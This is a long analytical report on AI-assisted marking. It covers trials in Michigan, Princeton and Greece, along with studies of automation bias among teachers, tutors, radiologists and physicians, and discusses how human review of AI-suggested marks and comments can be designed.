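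The researchers partly guarded against this. The comments contained hints rather than answers, so students could not copy the model's wording into their essays. A human expert also checked 60 randomly chosen essays item by item, making 2,100 judgements in all, and GPT-4o's judgement matched the expert's on 84.6% of them. However, an overall error rate cannot show whether the errors favoured one group, and a 5-point gain is small beside a 15% error rate. The expert needed more than 13 hours for the 60 essays. At that pace, blind human marking of all the final drafts, nearly 700, would take about 150 hours, but it would settle the question.

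A second program, built on GPT-4.1, rated the comments. It judged 89% of the critical comments written with FeedbackWriter to be actionable, compared with 76% of those written without it, and found a supportive tone in 97% compared with 81%. The researchers checked its ratings against 100 hand-labelled comments and found close agreement. Accuracy was similar, at 98% and 96%, as one would expect if knowledgeable assistants approved every comment sent.

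### What an 88.7% match can mean

In the essays marked with FeedbackWriter, the assistants left 21,523 of the program's verdicts (88.7%) unchanged and changed 2,747. Lu and colleagues treat this as support for the program's accuracy, and it may well be, since a good program and a careful assistant would agree most of the time. But the unchanged verdicts also include any that the assistants never looked at.

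The expert check helps to separate the two explanations. The expert disagreed with GPT-4o on 15.4% of items, while the assistants changed only 11.3%. Even if every change they made corrected a real error, about 4% of the verdicts, or 1,000 in total, stood although the expert would have rejected them. (The paper's per-essay counts add up to only about 1,990 changes, not 2,747, which would make the shortfall larger.)

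Some of that 4% may be honest disagreement, since one expert's judgement is not definitive. In interviews the semester before, one assistant expected a "thoughtful" solution to include an explanation of why it would work, while another accepted a solution that the student had simply named. Newer models did barely better against the same expert, with GPT-5 matching 85.8% of the judgements and Gemini 3 Pro 85.7%. Because three models from two companies reached almost the same level of agreement, the limit may lie in the wording of the rubric or in the expert's own reading of it.

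The pattern across the two assignments is harder to explain away. These are the assistants' average actions per essay:

| | Assignment 1, first draft | Assignment 1, final draft | Assignment 2, first draft | Assignment 2, final draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed | 4.7 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Program's comments inserted | 3.6 | 4.2 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Stock comments inserted | 2.8 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.1 |

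The assistants changed about one in seven of the program's verdicts on the first assignment and one in fifty on the second. The researchers attribute the drop to the second rubric, whose items were clearer and broken into smaller parts. Growing trust in the program cannot be the reason, because the groups had swapped and the assistants using it for the second assignment had not used it before. They may have been less inclined to change its verdicts, or more tired by the end of the semester.

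The expert's figures limit how much the better rubric can explain. The 60 essays were split evenly between the two assignments. If the program was wrong on only 2% of items in the second assignment, it must have been wrong on about 29% in the first to average 15.4%, and the assistants on the first changed about half that many. If it was wrong equally often in both, the assistants on the second missed nearly all of its errors. Either way, on at least one assignment the assistants kept many verdicts that the expert would have changed.

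The assistants' marks were also closer together when they used FeedbackWriter. The researchers count this as a gain in consistency, and it did help students, whose marks depended less on which section they were in. But people who follow the same program will agree with one another whether or not it is right. A cleaner test would compare GPT-4o's marks with those the assistants gave without suggestions. The closer that agreement came to the nearly nine items in ten seen with suggestions, the more the original figure would reflect accuracy rather than deference.

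### When assistants changed or ignored a suggestion

In interviews, all the assistants said they kept in mind that the program could be wrong and formed their own view before checking its verdict. Some said they reread the highlighted passage to see why the program had disagreed with them, and several said this had caught errors they had missed. The assistants corrected verdicts because they used them to work out the score. They moved the highlighting only 11 times in 703 essays, because they no longer needed it once they had found the relevant sentence.

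The teaching assistants found the program too strict more often than too lenient, and they preferred it that way. When the program wrongly marks an item "missing", it suggests a critical comment that the assistant has to read before she can insert it, but a wrong "met" gives her nothing to react to. One assistant said that if the program wrongly called an item good, "I might skip over something." Lu and colleagues therefore suggest making such programs stricter. That suits first drafts better than final ones, where a wrong "missing" that the assistant overlooks lowers the student's mark.

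The "substitutes" item is an example of the more dangerous mistake. The researchers say the model often accepts "substitutes" alone, although the instructors want the full term.

About half of the 6,121 comments that assistants wrote with FeedbackWriter started from the program's suggestions, and another 22% started from stock comments. They preferred the program's comments for being specific to the essay, and the stock comments because the instructor had already approved them. After inserting either kind, they edited it 806 times, or about 18% of the time, for reasons such as these:

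- The hint was too vague, so they added a pointer to the line of the essay or of the assignment that mattered.
- The student had nearly met the item and might think it was finished, so they explained what was still missing.
- A student had missed a whole concept, so they replaced several small comments with one about the concept.
- The comment was too long, and they expected the student to skip it.

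All of these depend on knowing how a student will read a comment, which the program was not designed to judge. Assistants sent the other 82% of inserted comments to students unchanged. That may be fine for a well-drafted question, but it is hard to know how many of these comments the assistants considered carefully before sending.

### The conditions behind the result

The assistants had all earned an A or A+ in the course, won the job in a competitive process and taken a semester of training in giving feedback. They met every week to agree on standards. The program therefore improved on the comments of people who were already good at writing them. The assistants' skill also made the trial a favourable test of human checking. A tired teacher with 150 scripts, or a temporary marker who half remembers the subject, would probably change fewer wrong verdicts than a trained assistant with 32.

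The rubric also took a lot of work. Two instructors, one of whom had taught the course more than 50 times, helped refine the program over two semesters, and the team met them weekly for four months. They rewrote items that people could interpret but the model could not. "Perform a thorough welfare analysis" became an instruction to explain why deadweight loss (value that nobody receives because a market is inefficient) exists and to mention that it is large. A lecturer who uploads last year's rubric probably won't get the same results. The clearer rubric was useful in itself, and the assistants without suggestions had it as well. Items that the assistants and the program keep scoring differently are good candidates for rewriting.

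The method also suits essays for which the instructor can list in advance what a good answer contains. Lu and colleagues expect it to work less well where quality depends on style or on how the argument is structured.

The university's own account, Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them*, claims more than the trial showed. No group of students received the program's comments directly, so the trial cannot show how much the teaching assistants added. The assistants changed 11.3% of the verdicts, which suggests that they added something.

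### Making the marker decide first

Before building FeedbackWriter, the team watched five experienced assistants work over a semester. The assistants asked for a way to make their own judgement before reading the computer's. The finished program doesn't enforce that order, so an assistant can read the computer's judgement before the essay.

*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a Princeton University machine learning course in autumn 2025, with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students who agreed to take part. The assistants had to grade every homework answer, but written comments were optional and had historically been rare. Assistants had to finish grading an answer and click "Done Grading" before they could see any AI comment. For a randomly chosen half of the answers, a draft comment written by OpenAI's o4-mini then appeared, which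 the assistant could use, edit or ignore.

The assistants graded each answer before seeing the draft, so it could not influence their grade. After seeing the drafts, they said they would have given a lower grade to 3.9% of the answers, about 55. One called the drafts an "attention check" that caught small errors in long answers when he or she had got lazy. Nobody verified whether the lower grades would have been right, but grading first lets a program catch a person's mistakes without its own mistakes influencing the initial grade.

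Assistants commented on about a fifth of answers without a draft, and on 10.8 percentage points more when they had one. Students rated the comments equally useful with and without drafts. Three course experts compared 105 matched pairs of comments without knowing which comment in each pair had been written with a draft. They preferred the one written with a draft in 65 pairs and the one written without in four.

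British universities and colleges have reached a similar arrangement by trial and error. Jisc, which provides them with digital services, began a year-long pilot of AI marking tools in 2025 that required a person to oversee all marking. In Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026), Tom Moule describes educators being steered by the computer's feedback, and the risk that checking becomes a glance before clicking "next". He does not attribute this to laziness, since the institutions adopted the tools to cut workload and checking everything thoroughly would undo that saving.

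Moule's recommended solution is "dual marking". The educator reads the work and makes notes before seeing the computer's comments, then gives the program notes on both the work and those comments, and the program writes a second draft. The educator judges the work as a whole and what stands out in it, while the program goes through the criteria and writes up the feedback. Graide, one of the pilot's tools, uses no language model. It suggests comments by finding patterns that link a piece of work to comments the same educator has given before, and she checks whether the suggestions fit her earlier judgements. This makes Graide less likely to introduce somebody else's standard, but it will repeat her mistakes.

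FeedbackWriter could adopt the stricter order fairly easily by hiding each verdict until the assistant had entered her own. Agreement between the two would then be evidence that the program's verdicts were accurate. Assistants would have to make about 35 extra decisions per essay, however, and they were already spending as long on each essay with the program as without it.

### Whether AI marking saves time

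Lu and colleagues measured the time between an assistant's first and last action on an essay and found it about the same with and without suggestions. For both groups, this measure includes breaks and misses any reading before the first click. It also leaves out the months that instructors worked on the rubric. With suggestions, the assistants wrote about 80% more words in their comments, so they wrote faster but did not finish sooner.

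In interviews, however, the assistants all described the suggestions as time-saving, and one said the work went "much quicker with the AI". Starting from a sentence feels quicker than facing an empty box, even if checking and editing use up the time saved.

The Princeton trial also timed the work and found that assistants spent an average of 10.6 seconds longer on the comment stage of each answer when they had a draft. Over the 1,410 answers that came with drafts, this adds up to about four hours, or a little over 20 minutes per assistant for the semester. Part of the increase came from writing comments they would otherwise have skipped, but even among answers that did get a comment, the drafts did not make the writing any faster. Proofreading the drafts took time, and the assistants did less of it as the semester went on. They used the draft in 60% of their comments on the first homework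 and 34% on the fourth. One stopped reading the drafts when the aim was to "just get this done", which suggests that the drafts did not save that assistant time.

Neither trial fully tested AI marking, because assistants still read all the students' work themselves and the Princeton drafts arrived after the grading was over. In both, when a person approved each suggested comment, students got more feedback for the same or slightly more staff effort. If the same is true of checking drafted marks, the hypothetical teacher with 150 scripts would save no time.

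Surveys give a much more optimistic picture. In Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), American teachers who used AI at least weekly in 2024–25 estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week, which Gallup converts into six weeks per school year. This figure covers much more than marking. Gallup asked teachers to estimate their savings to the nearest half hour on each of six tasks, from making worksheets to administrative work, and added up the answers. Grading and feedback together were only one of the six, and only 16% of teachers used AI to grade at least monthly. The weekly users had also chosen to use AI, and people who found that it wasted their time would have stopped.

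A survey of 1,033 teachers in Britain in June 2026 produced smaller figures. Kenney (2026), in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*, reports that half of those using AI thought it had eased their workload, but only about a third worked fewer hours. Regular users most often reported saving one or two hours a week, and 7% reported saving more than five. Most said that other demands took up the time saved, and 8% used AI to mark. The survey's sponsor, the educational technology show BETT, had no obvious interest in understating the savings.

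Teachers' estimates may be right for some tasks and wrong for others. A randomised trial with 259 teachers in England found that those using ChatGPT with a guide spent 31% less time planning lessons, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Could using ChatGPT and guide cut teachers' planning time?* Whittaker's *Using ChatGPT can cut lesson planning by 31%* gives the saving as 25.3 minutes. A teacher can judge a worksheet at a glance, but she has to read an essay to know whether a comment on it is right, so a program that drafts comments does not save her the reading time.

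Developers' larger claims for marking tend to depend on how they count this checking. *Pensieve Grader* (2025) describes a program for handwritten science and maths answers and puts the saving at 40% to 80%. The figure comes from a formula:

$$t_{\text{with}} = t_{\text{avg}}\,(IJ - c)$$

Here *I* is the number of students, *J* the number of questions, *t*<sub>avg</sub> the average time to mark one answer, and *c* the number of answers that the program marked correctly and with high confidence. The formula assumes that those answers take the teacher no time. With 200 students, five questions and one minute per answer, marking everything by hand takes 1,000 minutes. If the program handles 600 answers, the formula gives a saving of 60%. If the teacher spends 20 seconds confirming each of the 600, the saving falls to 40%. The formula also assumes that she already knows which of the confident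 marks are correct, but she can find that out only by checking them.

In No More Marking's *An AI marking case study*, one teacher finished her judging in under 20 minutes. The company's writer, a former English teacher, would have expected to need at least four hours. That figure is a guess, but the gap is too big to dismiss. The teacher was probably quick because, as the case study notes, she had been reading her students' drafts throughout the unit and so had done much of the reading before she began judging.

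These figures suggest that AI marking saves substantial time when people stop reading some of the work, and that the savings shrink as they check more of it. Moule similarly says in Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* (2026) that academics may get no time back but could "do more with the same", giving richer comments for the same effort. *Jisc's pilot reflections favour formative uses of AI feedback* (2026), a post on the blog of the software company Student Voice AI, describes Jisc's report of 3 November as favouring limited jobs such as expanding an educator's notes into full comments, where the educator has already read the work and the program saves only the typing.

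## Greece: do teachers correct a wrong mark when told a computer gave it?

Rules that require a person to approve a computer's mark assume that the person will notice a wrong one. In the Michigan trial, the teaching assistants left nearly nine in ten of the program's verdicts unchanged, but Lu and colleagues could not fully tell whether those verdicts were right or whether nobody had questioned them. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in Greece that tested the assumption more directly, because every suggested mark was wrong. The researchers showed 1,339 teachers a student's work already marked 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithm had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

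### One teacher's screen

A science teacher in the group shown a harsh mark from an algorithm sees an exercise in her own subject with its five answers, four labelled correct and one incorrect. Her screen also shows the mark, a 5, described as coming from an algorithmic grading system. She types the mark she thinks the work deserves.

Four right answers out of five are worth 8, so the 5 is three marks too low. In the lenient version, the list has one right answer and four wrong ones, so the fair mark is 2 and the same 5 is three marks too high. If each answer is worth two marks, no number of right answers adds up to 5, so a teacher who counted would see the mistake at once.

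The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one:

$$\text{gap} = |\text{teacher's mark} - \text{fair mark}|$$

If the science teacher gives 8, her gap is 0. If she raises the mark only to 6, the gap is |6 − 8| = 2, and if she leaves it at 5, the gap is 3. A mark of 10 would also give a gap of 2, because the measure ignores direction. The results were similar when the researchers took direction into account.

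### What the AI label changed

The survey software assigned teachers at random to the harsh or lenient version and to one of the two labels. These were the average gaps:

| | Colleague's mark | Algorithm's mark | Estimated effect of the AI label | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (p = 0.003) | 0.104 to 0.496 |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (p = 0.685) | −0.627 to 0.412 |

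When a mark was too harsh, teachers left more of the error uncorrected if they thought an algorithm had given it. The published figure of 22% is the estimated difference of 0.300 marks divided by the average error of 1.384 marks left under the human label. That estimate comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics. Without the adjustment, the difference between the two averages is 0.200 marks, or 14%. Both differences are within the estimate's interval, so the algorithm label probably lowered the student's mark by between a tenth of a mark and half a mark.

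News reports went a little further. Dolan (2026) writes in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that teachers were less likely to correct the AI's mark. But the gap is in average distance, so it could mean that more teachers left the 5 alone or that all of them corrected it a little less. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or given the fair 8, about 46 in 100 would have kept a colleague's mark and 53 in 100 the algorithm's.

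The label made no detectable difference to how teachers corrected the lenient mark. The estimate is imprecise, though, and its interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues also ran a model that combined the harsh and lenient versions, and the label's effect differed significantly between them. Teachers corrected the lenient mark less fully than the harsh one, regardless of who had supposedly given it. This may be partly because teachers are reluctant to give anyone a mark as low as 2.

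The study is less firmly preregistered than its description suggests. In *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) publicly registered a plan for 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label, with no mention of splitting them by harsh and lenient marks. They also planned to measure how close teachers came to the first grader's mark, rather than the fair mark. That change matters little, because the two distances add up to three for any mark between 5 and the fair mark. But averaging the harsh and lenient estimates gives an effect of only about 0.1 of a mark, which could easily be chance. The main finding therefore depends on this unregistered split, and the study would be worth repeating.

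### The number mattered more than the label

A teacher who ignored the displayed 5 and counted the right answers would have had a gap of zero. When the harsh mark was attributed to a colleague, the average gap was 1.384 out of a possible 3, so teachers kept nearly half the error. Attributing the mark to an AI added at most 0.3 to the gap. On these figures, seeing a mark had more than four times the effect of being told that it came from an AI rather than a colleague.

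The comparison probably overstates the effect of anchoring, because no group of teachers marked the same exercise without a suggested mark. Before the experiment, every teacher marked a sample exercise unaided, and those marks had a standard deviation of more than two points. They varied partly because the exercises differed by subject, but teachers who vary so much would not all have given exactly 8 or 2, even with a list of right answers. Still, the largest gaps were for low marks in the harsh version and high marks in the lenient one, and in both cases the teachers had erred towards the 5, as expected with anchoring.

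This means a school that hid the source of a suggested mark would remove only the smaller part of the problem. A first marker's number on an exam script can mislead a second marker even when no computer is involved.

### Who deferred to the algorithm

The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers under 51 (0.463), those with a postgraduate degree (0.442), humanities teachers (0.533) and those who rated their technological skills highly (0.486). The effect was small and could have been zero for older teachers, those with only a first degree, science and maths teachers and those less confident with technology. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou calls this "counterintuitive and concerning", because the teachers most affected are also the most likely to bring AI into schools.

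The differences between groups are less certain. Splitting the harsh version in two leaves roughly 340 teachers in each group, and a significant effect in only one group does not show that the groups differ. The intervals overlap for some comparisons, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution. The median teacher also rated her technological skills at 4 on a scale from −5 to 5, so the "less confident" half included people who thought they were quite good with computers. The safer conclusion is that there is no sign that youth or technological confidence protects teachers from being influenced by a wrong mark.

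### Did teachers take harshness for competence?

After giving their marks, the teachers rated the original grader's ability, fairness, good intentions, responsibility and grasp of the reasons for the mark. The researchers then estimated how much of the label's effect each rating explained. Perceived ability accounted for 0.218 of the 0.300 effect, or 73%, and perceived responsibility for 0.143, or 47%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because the researchers analysed each rating separately and the ratings overlap a lot. Megalokonomou interprets this to mean that people see strictness in an AI as competence and give it less credit when it is generous.

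It is plausible that the AI label has this effect by making the grader seem more able, but the evidence is weak. Teachers rated the grader after marking, so that the ratings could not influence the marks. But a teacher who has just left a 5 in place has a reason to think well of whoever suggested it, so that decision may have shaped the rating. Goulas and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with another result in the paper, that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both the harsh and lenient versions. The effect on the marks does not depend on this explanation.

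### How far the result carries

All the teachers worked in Greece, and they were older and better qualified than Greek teachers in general. Each marked one exercise in an online survey that took a median of 7.2 minutes, and no student's grade depended on the mark. A teacher with a real class knows the students and has to answer to them. She also sees many of the program's marks, so she may learn where it makes mistakes.

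The task was also unusually easy because the list of right answers made the mistake visible, which is rarely possible with an essay. Even so, teachers on average left about half the error uncorrected. Real marking is more ambiguous and often done in a hurry, which the researchers think could make teachers either rely more on the computer or think harder. Some survey respondents may also have paid little attention because nothing was at stake. That would have widened the gap under both labels, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two labels.

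### What teachers say about AI marking

The same teachers were doubtful about AI marking when the researchers asked them directly. On a scale from −5 to 5, their average belief that AI can mark fairly was 0.03, their willingness to let it mark was −1.03, and their view of whether this would be ethical was −1.33. Opinions varied widely. Nearly half used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons, and about a quarter had never tried it. Three out of four written comments that expressed reservations were about moral concerns that a more accurate program would not resolve, mainly that AI cannot take account of a student's circumstances, such as illness or abuse at home.

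Megalokonomou told Dolan that teachers' "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". That fairly describes the averages, but it may not be true of individuals, because the paper reports that teachers who thought the algorithm more able left more of its harsh mark in place.

The 19 Washington teachers in the 2025 pilot had similar doubts. They liked the program's comments but distrusted its scores. One asked her students whether AI could mark all their work, and they all said no because they wanted to know that she was reading it. Another said that puzzled students came to her when the program wrote a glowing comment beside a low score.

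The researchers paid these teachers, who had volunteered and so may have been more open to AI than most. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025), a longer account of the same pilot, reports that 57% of the participants had never used AI for assessment before. Four of its nine authors work for the company that makes the platform. Nobody in the pilot counted how many wrong scores the teachers missed. The mistakes they described to Tian and colleagues were easy to see, such as a score out of the wrong total, but a 6 that should have been an 8 is harder to notice.

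### People helped by AI who do worse than the AI

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, tested both kinds of mistake, accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice. Their 95 participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising effort instead of just saying "good job". About half were trained tutors and the rest came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. GPT-4 supplied the advice, and the researchers chose items so that the advice was right 80% of the time.

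| | No AI | AI's verdict | Verdict with written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors: judgements correct | 69.6% | 70.3% | 72.6% |
| Others: judgements correct | 71.4% | 74.2% | 74.8% |
| Tutors: wrong where the AI was wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 75.0% |
| Others: wrong where the AI was wrong | 53.6% | 75.5% | 79.7% |
| Tutors: wrong where the AI was right | 25.1% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| Others: wrong where the AI was right | 22.3% | 13.4% | 11.5% |
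| Tutors: seconds per judgement | 6.7 | 5.9 | 10.3 |

The AI's advice helped people slightly on average, but every group scored below the 80% they would have got by copying it. The tutors' results show why. In each set of 20 judgements, the AI was right on 16 and wrong on four. When tutors saw its verdict, they made about 0.7 fewer mistakes on the 16 but about 0.6 more on the four, so their total number of mistakes barely changed.

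Chen and colleagues ask whether tasks like this need people at all. The comparison with the AI's 80% was possible only because experts had already judged every item, which nobody has done for a new pile of essays. Judging praise is also a much smaller task than judging an essay, and most of the tutors were in their early twenties. But the experiment shows that adding a person to a fairly good program does not automatically give better results than the program alone.

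The result for written reasons matters because marking programs usually give them. Goulas and colleagues recommend clearer explanations to improve oversight. Here, reasons made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, and tutors took about 75% longer over each judgement than with the verdict alone. Highlighting the relevant words also slowed judgements, but did not significantly increase people's tendency to follow bad advice.

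### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

If a person and a program combine their judgements poorly, it may be better for each to decide some cases alone. The best evidence comes from medicine. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI system that was more accurate than 78% of them. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists.

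The radiologists moved towards the AI's predictions but did not become more accurate on average. They did better where the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worse where it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view, and treated the two as independent opinions although both came largely from the same X-ray. A teacher could make the same mistake with an essay. If its vocabulary impresses her and also raises the program's mark, the high mark adds little to what she already thinks, but it may feel like confirmation.

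The researchers then calculated who should decide each case. For one condition, they found that if a missed diagnosis is serious enough, a radiologist should handle about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction, and the AI should decide the rest alone. They conclude that radiologists should work "next to as opposed to with AI". If radiologists were better trained to combine the AI's prediction with their own judgement, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI help.

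This supports the routing arrangement for marking only indirectly. The radiology system was an older kind of AI that gives a probability for each condition, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their conclusion holds for generative AI. A language model scoring an essay gives a mark, often close to the middle of the scale, and a school would still need a way to tell which marks to trust.

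Two studies of university exams suggest different ways to divide the marking between AI and people. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides the answers by the AI's mark. It recommends accepting the AI's full marks on high-stakes exams and having people mark mainly the partly correct or ambiguous answers. This saves teachers from reading the answers that need the least comment. However, if the AI wrongly gives full marks, nobody reads the answer and the student has no reason to complain.

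The student's total can also decide whether AI or a teacher does the marking. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports that an AI agent's totals on handwritten exams had a correlation of 0.97 with a human marker's but were 0.68 marks higher on average. The paper recommends against letting AI replace the instructor for students near a grade boundary, much as Texas now sends essays near a performance level to people. If the AI is generous, this rule is slightly unfair, because students near a boundary are held to the stricter human standard while everyone else keeps the extra two-thirds of a mark. This would rarely change grades but could change a class ranking, so the school should correct the AI's totals for the average difference before applying the rule.

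Dividing the work is more realistic about a teacher's time than asking her to check everything, because she has fewer scripts to read. The drawback is that no person reads some students' work, which is what the Washington students objected to.

### Marking before seeing the computer's mark

The simplest protection is for the teacher to decide on a mark before seeing the suggested one. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people saw a number either before or after the information they needed for an estimate. The paper measures anchoring by how much of the distance from that number to the true value people covered, so a lower share means stronger anchoring. They covered 51% when the number came first and 68% when it came last. With a suggested mark of 5 and a fair mark of 8, that is the difference between giving about 6.5 and about 7. If the Greek teachers' marks all lay between 5 and 8, they covered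 54% of the distance when the suggested mark was labelled as a colleague's and 47% when it was labelled as an algorithm's.

Showing the number last helps, but it still has an effect. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates before seeing the AI's figure, then moved about halfway towards it on average, whether or not it was better than their own. The effect was stronger under time pressure. Agarwal and colleagues also had 35 radiologists assess cases first without AI and then with it, and found no evidence that the order affected the quality of their diagnoses.

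Marking first therefore works best if the first mark is final, or if someone else settles any large difference. The Princeton teaching assistants had to finish grading before they saw a draft comment, so the draft could not affect the grade. But a teacher then cannot use the program to correct her own slips. One solution is to use the program afterwards as a second reader, or what the University of Cambridge (2026) calls a "second pair of eyes". If a second examiner then reviews the large differences without seeing either mark, the program can flag a possible mistake without supplying the new mark.

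### Hiding the suggested score

A program can also help without showing its answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a test on 122 questions that an AI model answered with low confidence and mostly got wrong. Showing people the model's leading answers made them much more accurate where the model was right but no better where it was wrong. This difference did not appear when people instead answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

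For an essay, the program could find the passages that are relevant to each criterion and leave the teacher to judge them. FeedbackWriter in Michigan did part of this by leaving the score box empty, though it still showed a verdict on each rubric item. Comments can also reveal the score, because a teacher who reads "an excellent, well-supported argument" before the essay has a fairly good idea of the program's mark.

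Hiding the computer's mark is most useful on the scripts that routing sends to a person. In the invented class of 150, the teacher got 30 scripts, 10 of them wrongly marked, and marked them in full with the computer's mark in view. If she caught half of those errors, the class was left with 10 wrong marks, 5 that she missed and 5 in scripts she was not sent. The example assumes that her unaided marks are right, so with the computer's mark hidden she would correct all 10 errors in the same five hours, and only the 5 in the other scripts would remain. Texas already hides the engine's score from its human scorers.

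### Planting known errors

A school can test whether its teachers catch wrong marks by deliberately including some. It would agree the right marks for a few scripts, attach wrong suggestions to them, mix them in with the rest, and count how many the teacher corrected. This would separate accuracy from deference, which was not possible with the Michigan figures.

A few planted errors would not be enough. A teacher who catches only half of the computer's mistakes would still catch all five planted errors about once in 32 tries. With ten, she would catch them all about once in 1,000 tries. The school would also have to make sure that no planted mark reached a student.

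To measure overreliance among doctors, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. The trial was partly a test of a nudge, a prompt meant to make the physicians match their scrutiny to the quality of the advice, and the errors were used to measure how well it worked. Neither this trial nor the Greek one was set up to test whether people check more carefully because they know that some suggestions are deliberately wrong.

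### Training teachers to check

Goulas and colleagues want teachers to learn how to audit a computer's marks, and Monash Business School says the team is developing a course on this. Megalokonomou thinks people need to see how their own judgement is likely to fail, because telling them AI can be wrong is not enough.

There is little evidence yet on whether such training works. General familiarity with technology did not protect the Greek teachers. In an earlier trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course in using AI, and researchers randomly assigned them advice with or without planted errors. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial could measure how much wrong advice worsened trained physicians' diagnostic reasoning, but not how much the training helped.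 A test for teachers would have to train a random half of them and then give both halves the same wrong marks.

### The follow-up trials

The Greek team has registered an experiment with the control group that the first one lacked. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes a plan to recruit 1,500 teachers. Some would see no suggested mark, some an AI's mark, and some the same mark with a short explanation. Some of the suggestions would be wrong, so the researchers could test whether explanations help teachers tell good advice from bad. Comparing the groups with and without a suggestion would show how much of the gap is due to anchoring. The trial was due to end in January 2026.

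A second trial, *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), was planned to run until July 2026. In it, 3,000 teachers would mark a real handwritten script shown under different student names. A third would mark it alone, a third with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with an assistant set up to be either fair or harsh. This would test whether a harsh assistant lowers marks when teachers can question it, and whether AI help reduces or increases bias linked to a student's name. Neither registration lists any results.

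## Automatically marked homework and the reports teachers read

In the Greek experiment, teachers could see which answers were right but still corrected only about half of the error in a wrong mark. Maths homework software avoids that problem because teachers aren't asked to approve the marks. ASSISTments, a free website from Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, checks each answer against a key as soon as the student types it. The teacher gets a report on the whole class and decides what to teach next, so the software replaces her marking but only supports her planning.

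### From one student's answer to the next day's lesson

*Scaling Teachers' Professional Development for ASSISTments* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how students do homework in ASSISTments. They work out the problems on paper and type in their answers. A right answer gets a green tick. After a wrong answer, students can try again, sometimes with hints, but they cannot go on to the next problem until they get it right. They earn full credit for solving a problem unaided and partial credit if they use hints or several attempts.

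Suppose 28 students do five problems on percentages. The fourth problem says that a shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount and asks for the original price. One student adds 20% of 40 and types 48. The program marks this wrong while she still has her working in front of her. After another attempt, she sees that $40 is 80% of the original price, divides 40 by 0.8 and gets 50.

The teacher's report is a grid with a row for each student and a column for each problem. Green means the student answered correctly on the first try, orange means the student reached the answer with hints, and red means the student had to see the answer to move on. Each column also shows the percentage of students who were right and any wrong answers that several students gave.

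| Problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right first time, out of 28 | 26 | 24 | 23 | 11 | 21 |
| Percentage | 93% | 86% | 82% | 39% | 75% |
| Common wrong answer | none | none | none | 48, from 12 students | none |

Without the report, the teacher might go through all five problems or ask who had trouble, and the students who had the most trouble may not put their hands up. With it, she can skip the first three problems, project the grid with the names hidden, and ask the class why 48 looks right for problem 4. Taking 20% off $48 leaves $38.40, not $40. The seven wrong answers to problem 5 were all different, which suggests slips, so she might leave those students to correct their own. If two students have red cells all the way across, she can sit down with them while the others work. She could also set a Skill Builder, a practice set on a single skill that a student finishes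 by getting, say, three answers in a row right.

### Why the marks matter less and the teaching decision more

Two examiners may disagree about an essay, and the language models in the British studies often disagreed with both, but the shirt problem has one correct answer, $50. The teacher therefore has no reason to check the 140 marks in this example, and she saves the time that the Michigan teaching assistants still spent reading. Feng and colleagues compared the time teachers spent setting and reviewing homework and giving feedback before and after they adopted ASSISTments. They valued the time saved at $22.55 per student, or about $1,100 per teacher, after subtracting the cost of the program and training.

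Automatic marking can still be wrong. Teachers told Feng and colleagues that students had trouble typing answers in the required format, and some Texas students lost marks through the same kind of fault. But with this homework, students find out at once and can try again. If the key accepted 0.5 and rejected 1/2, the report would list 1/2 as a common wrong answer, and the teacher would quickly see the fault. One wrong mark in a class of 28 changes the class percentage by less than four points, which would rarely change the teacher's plan.

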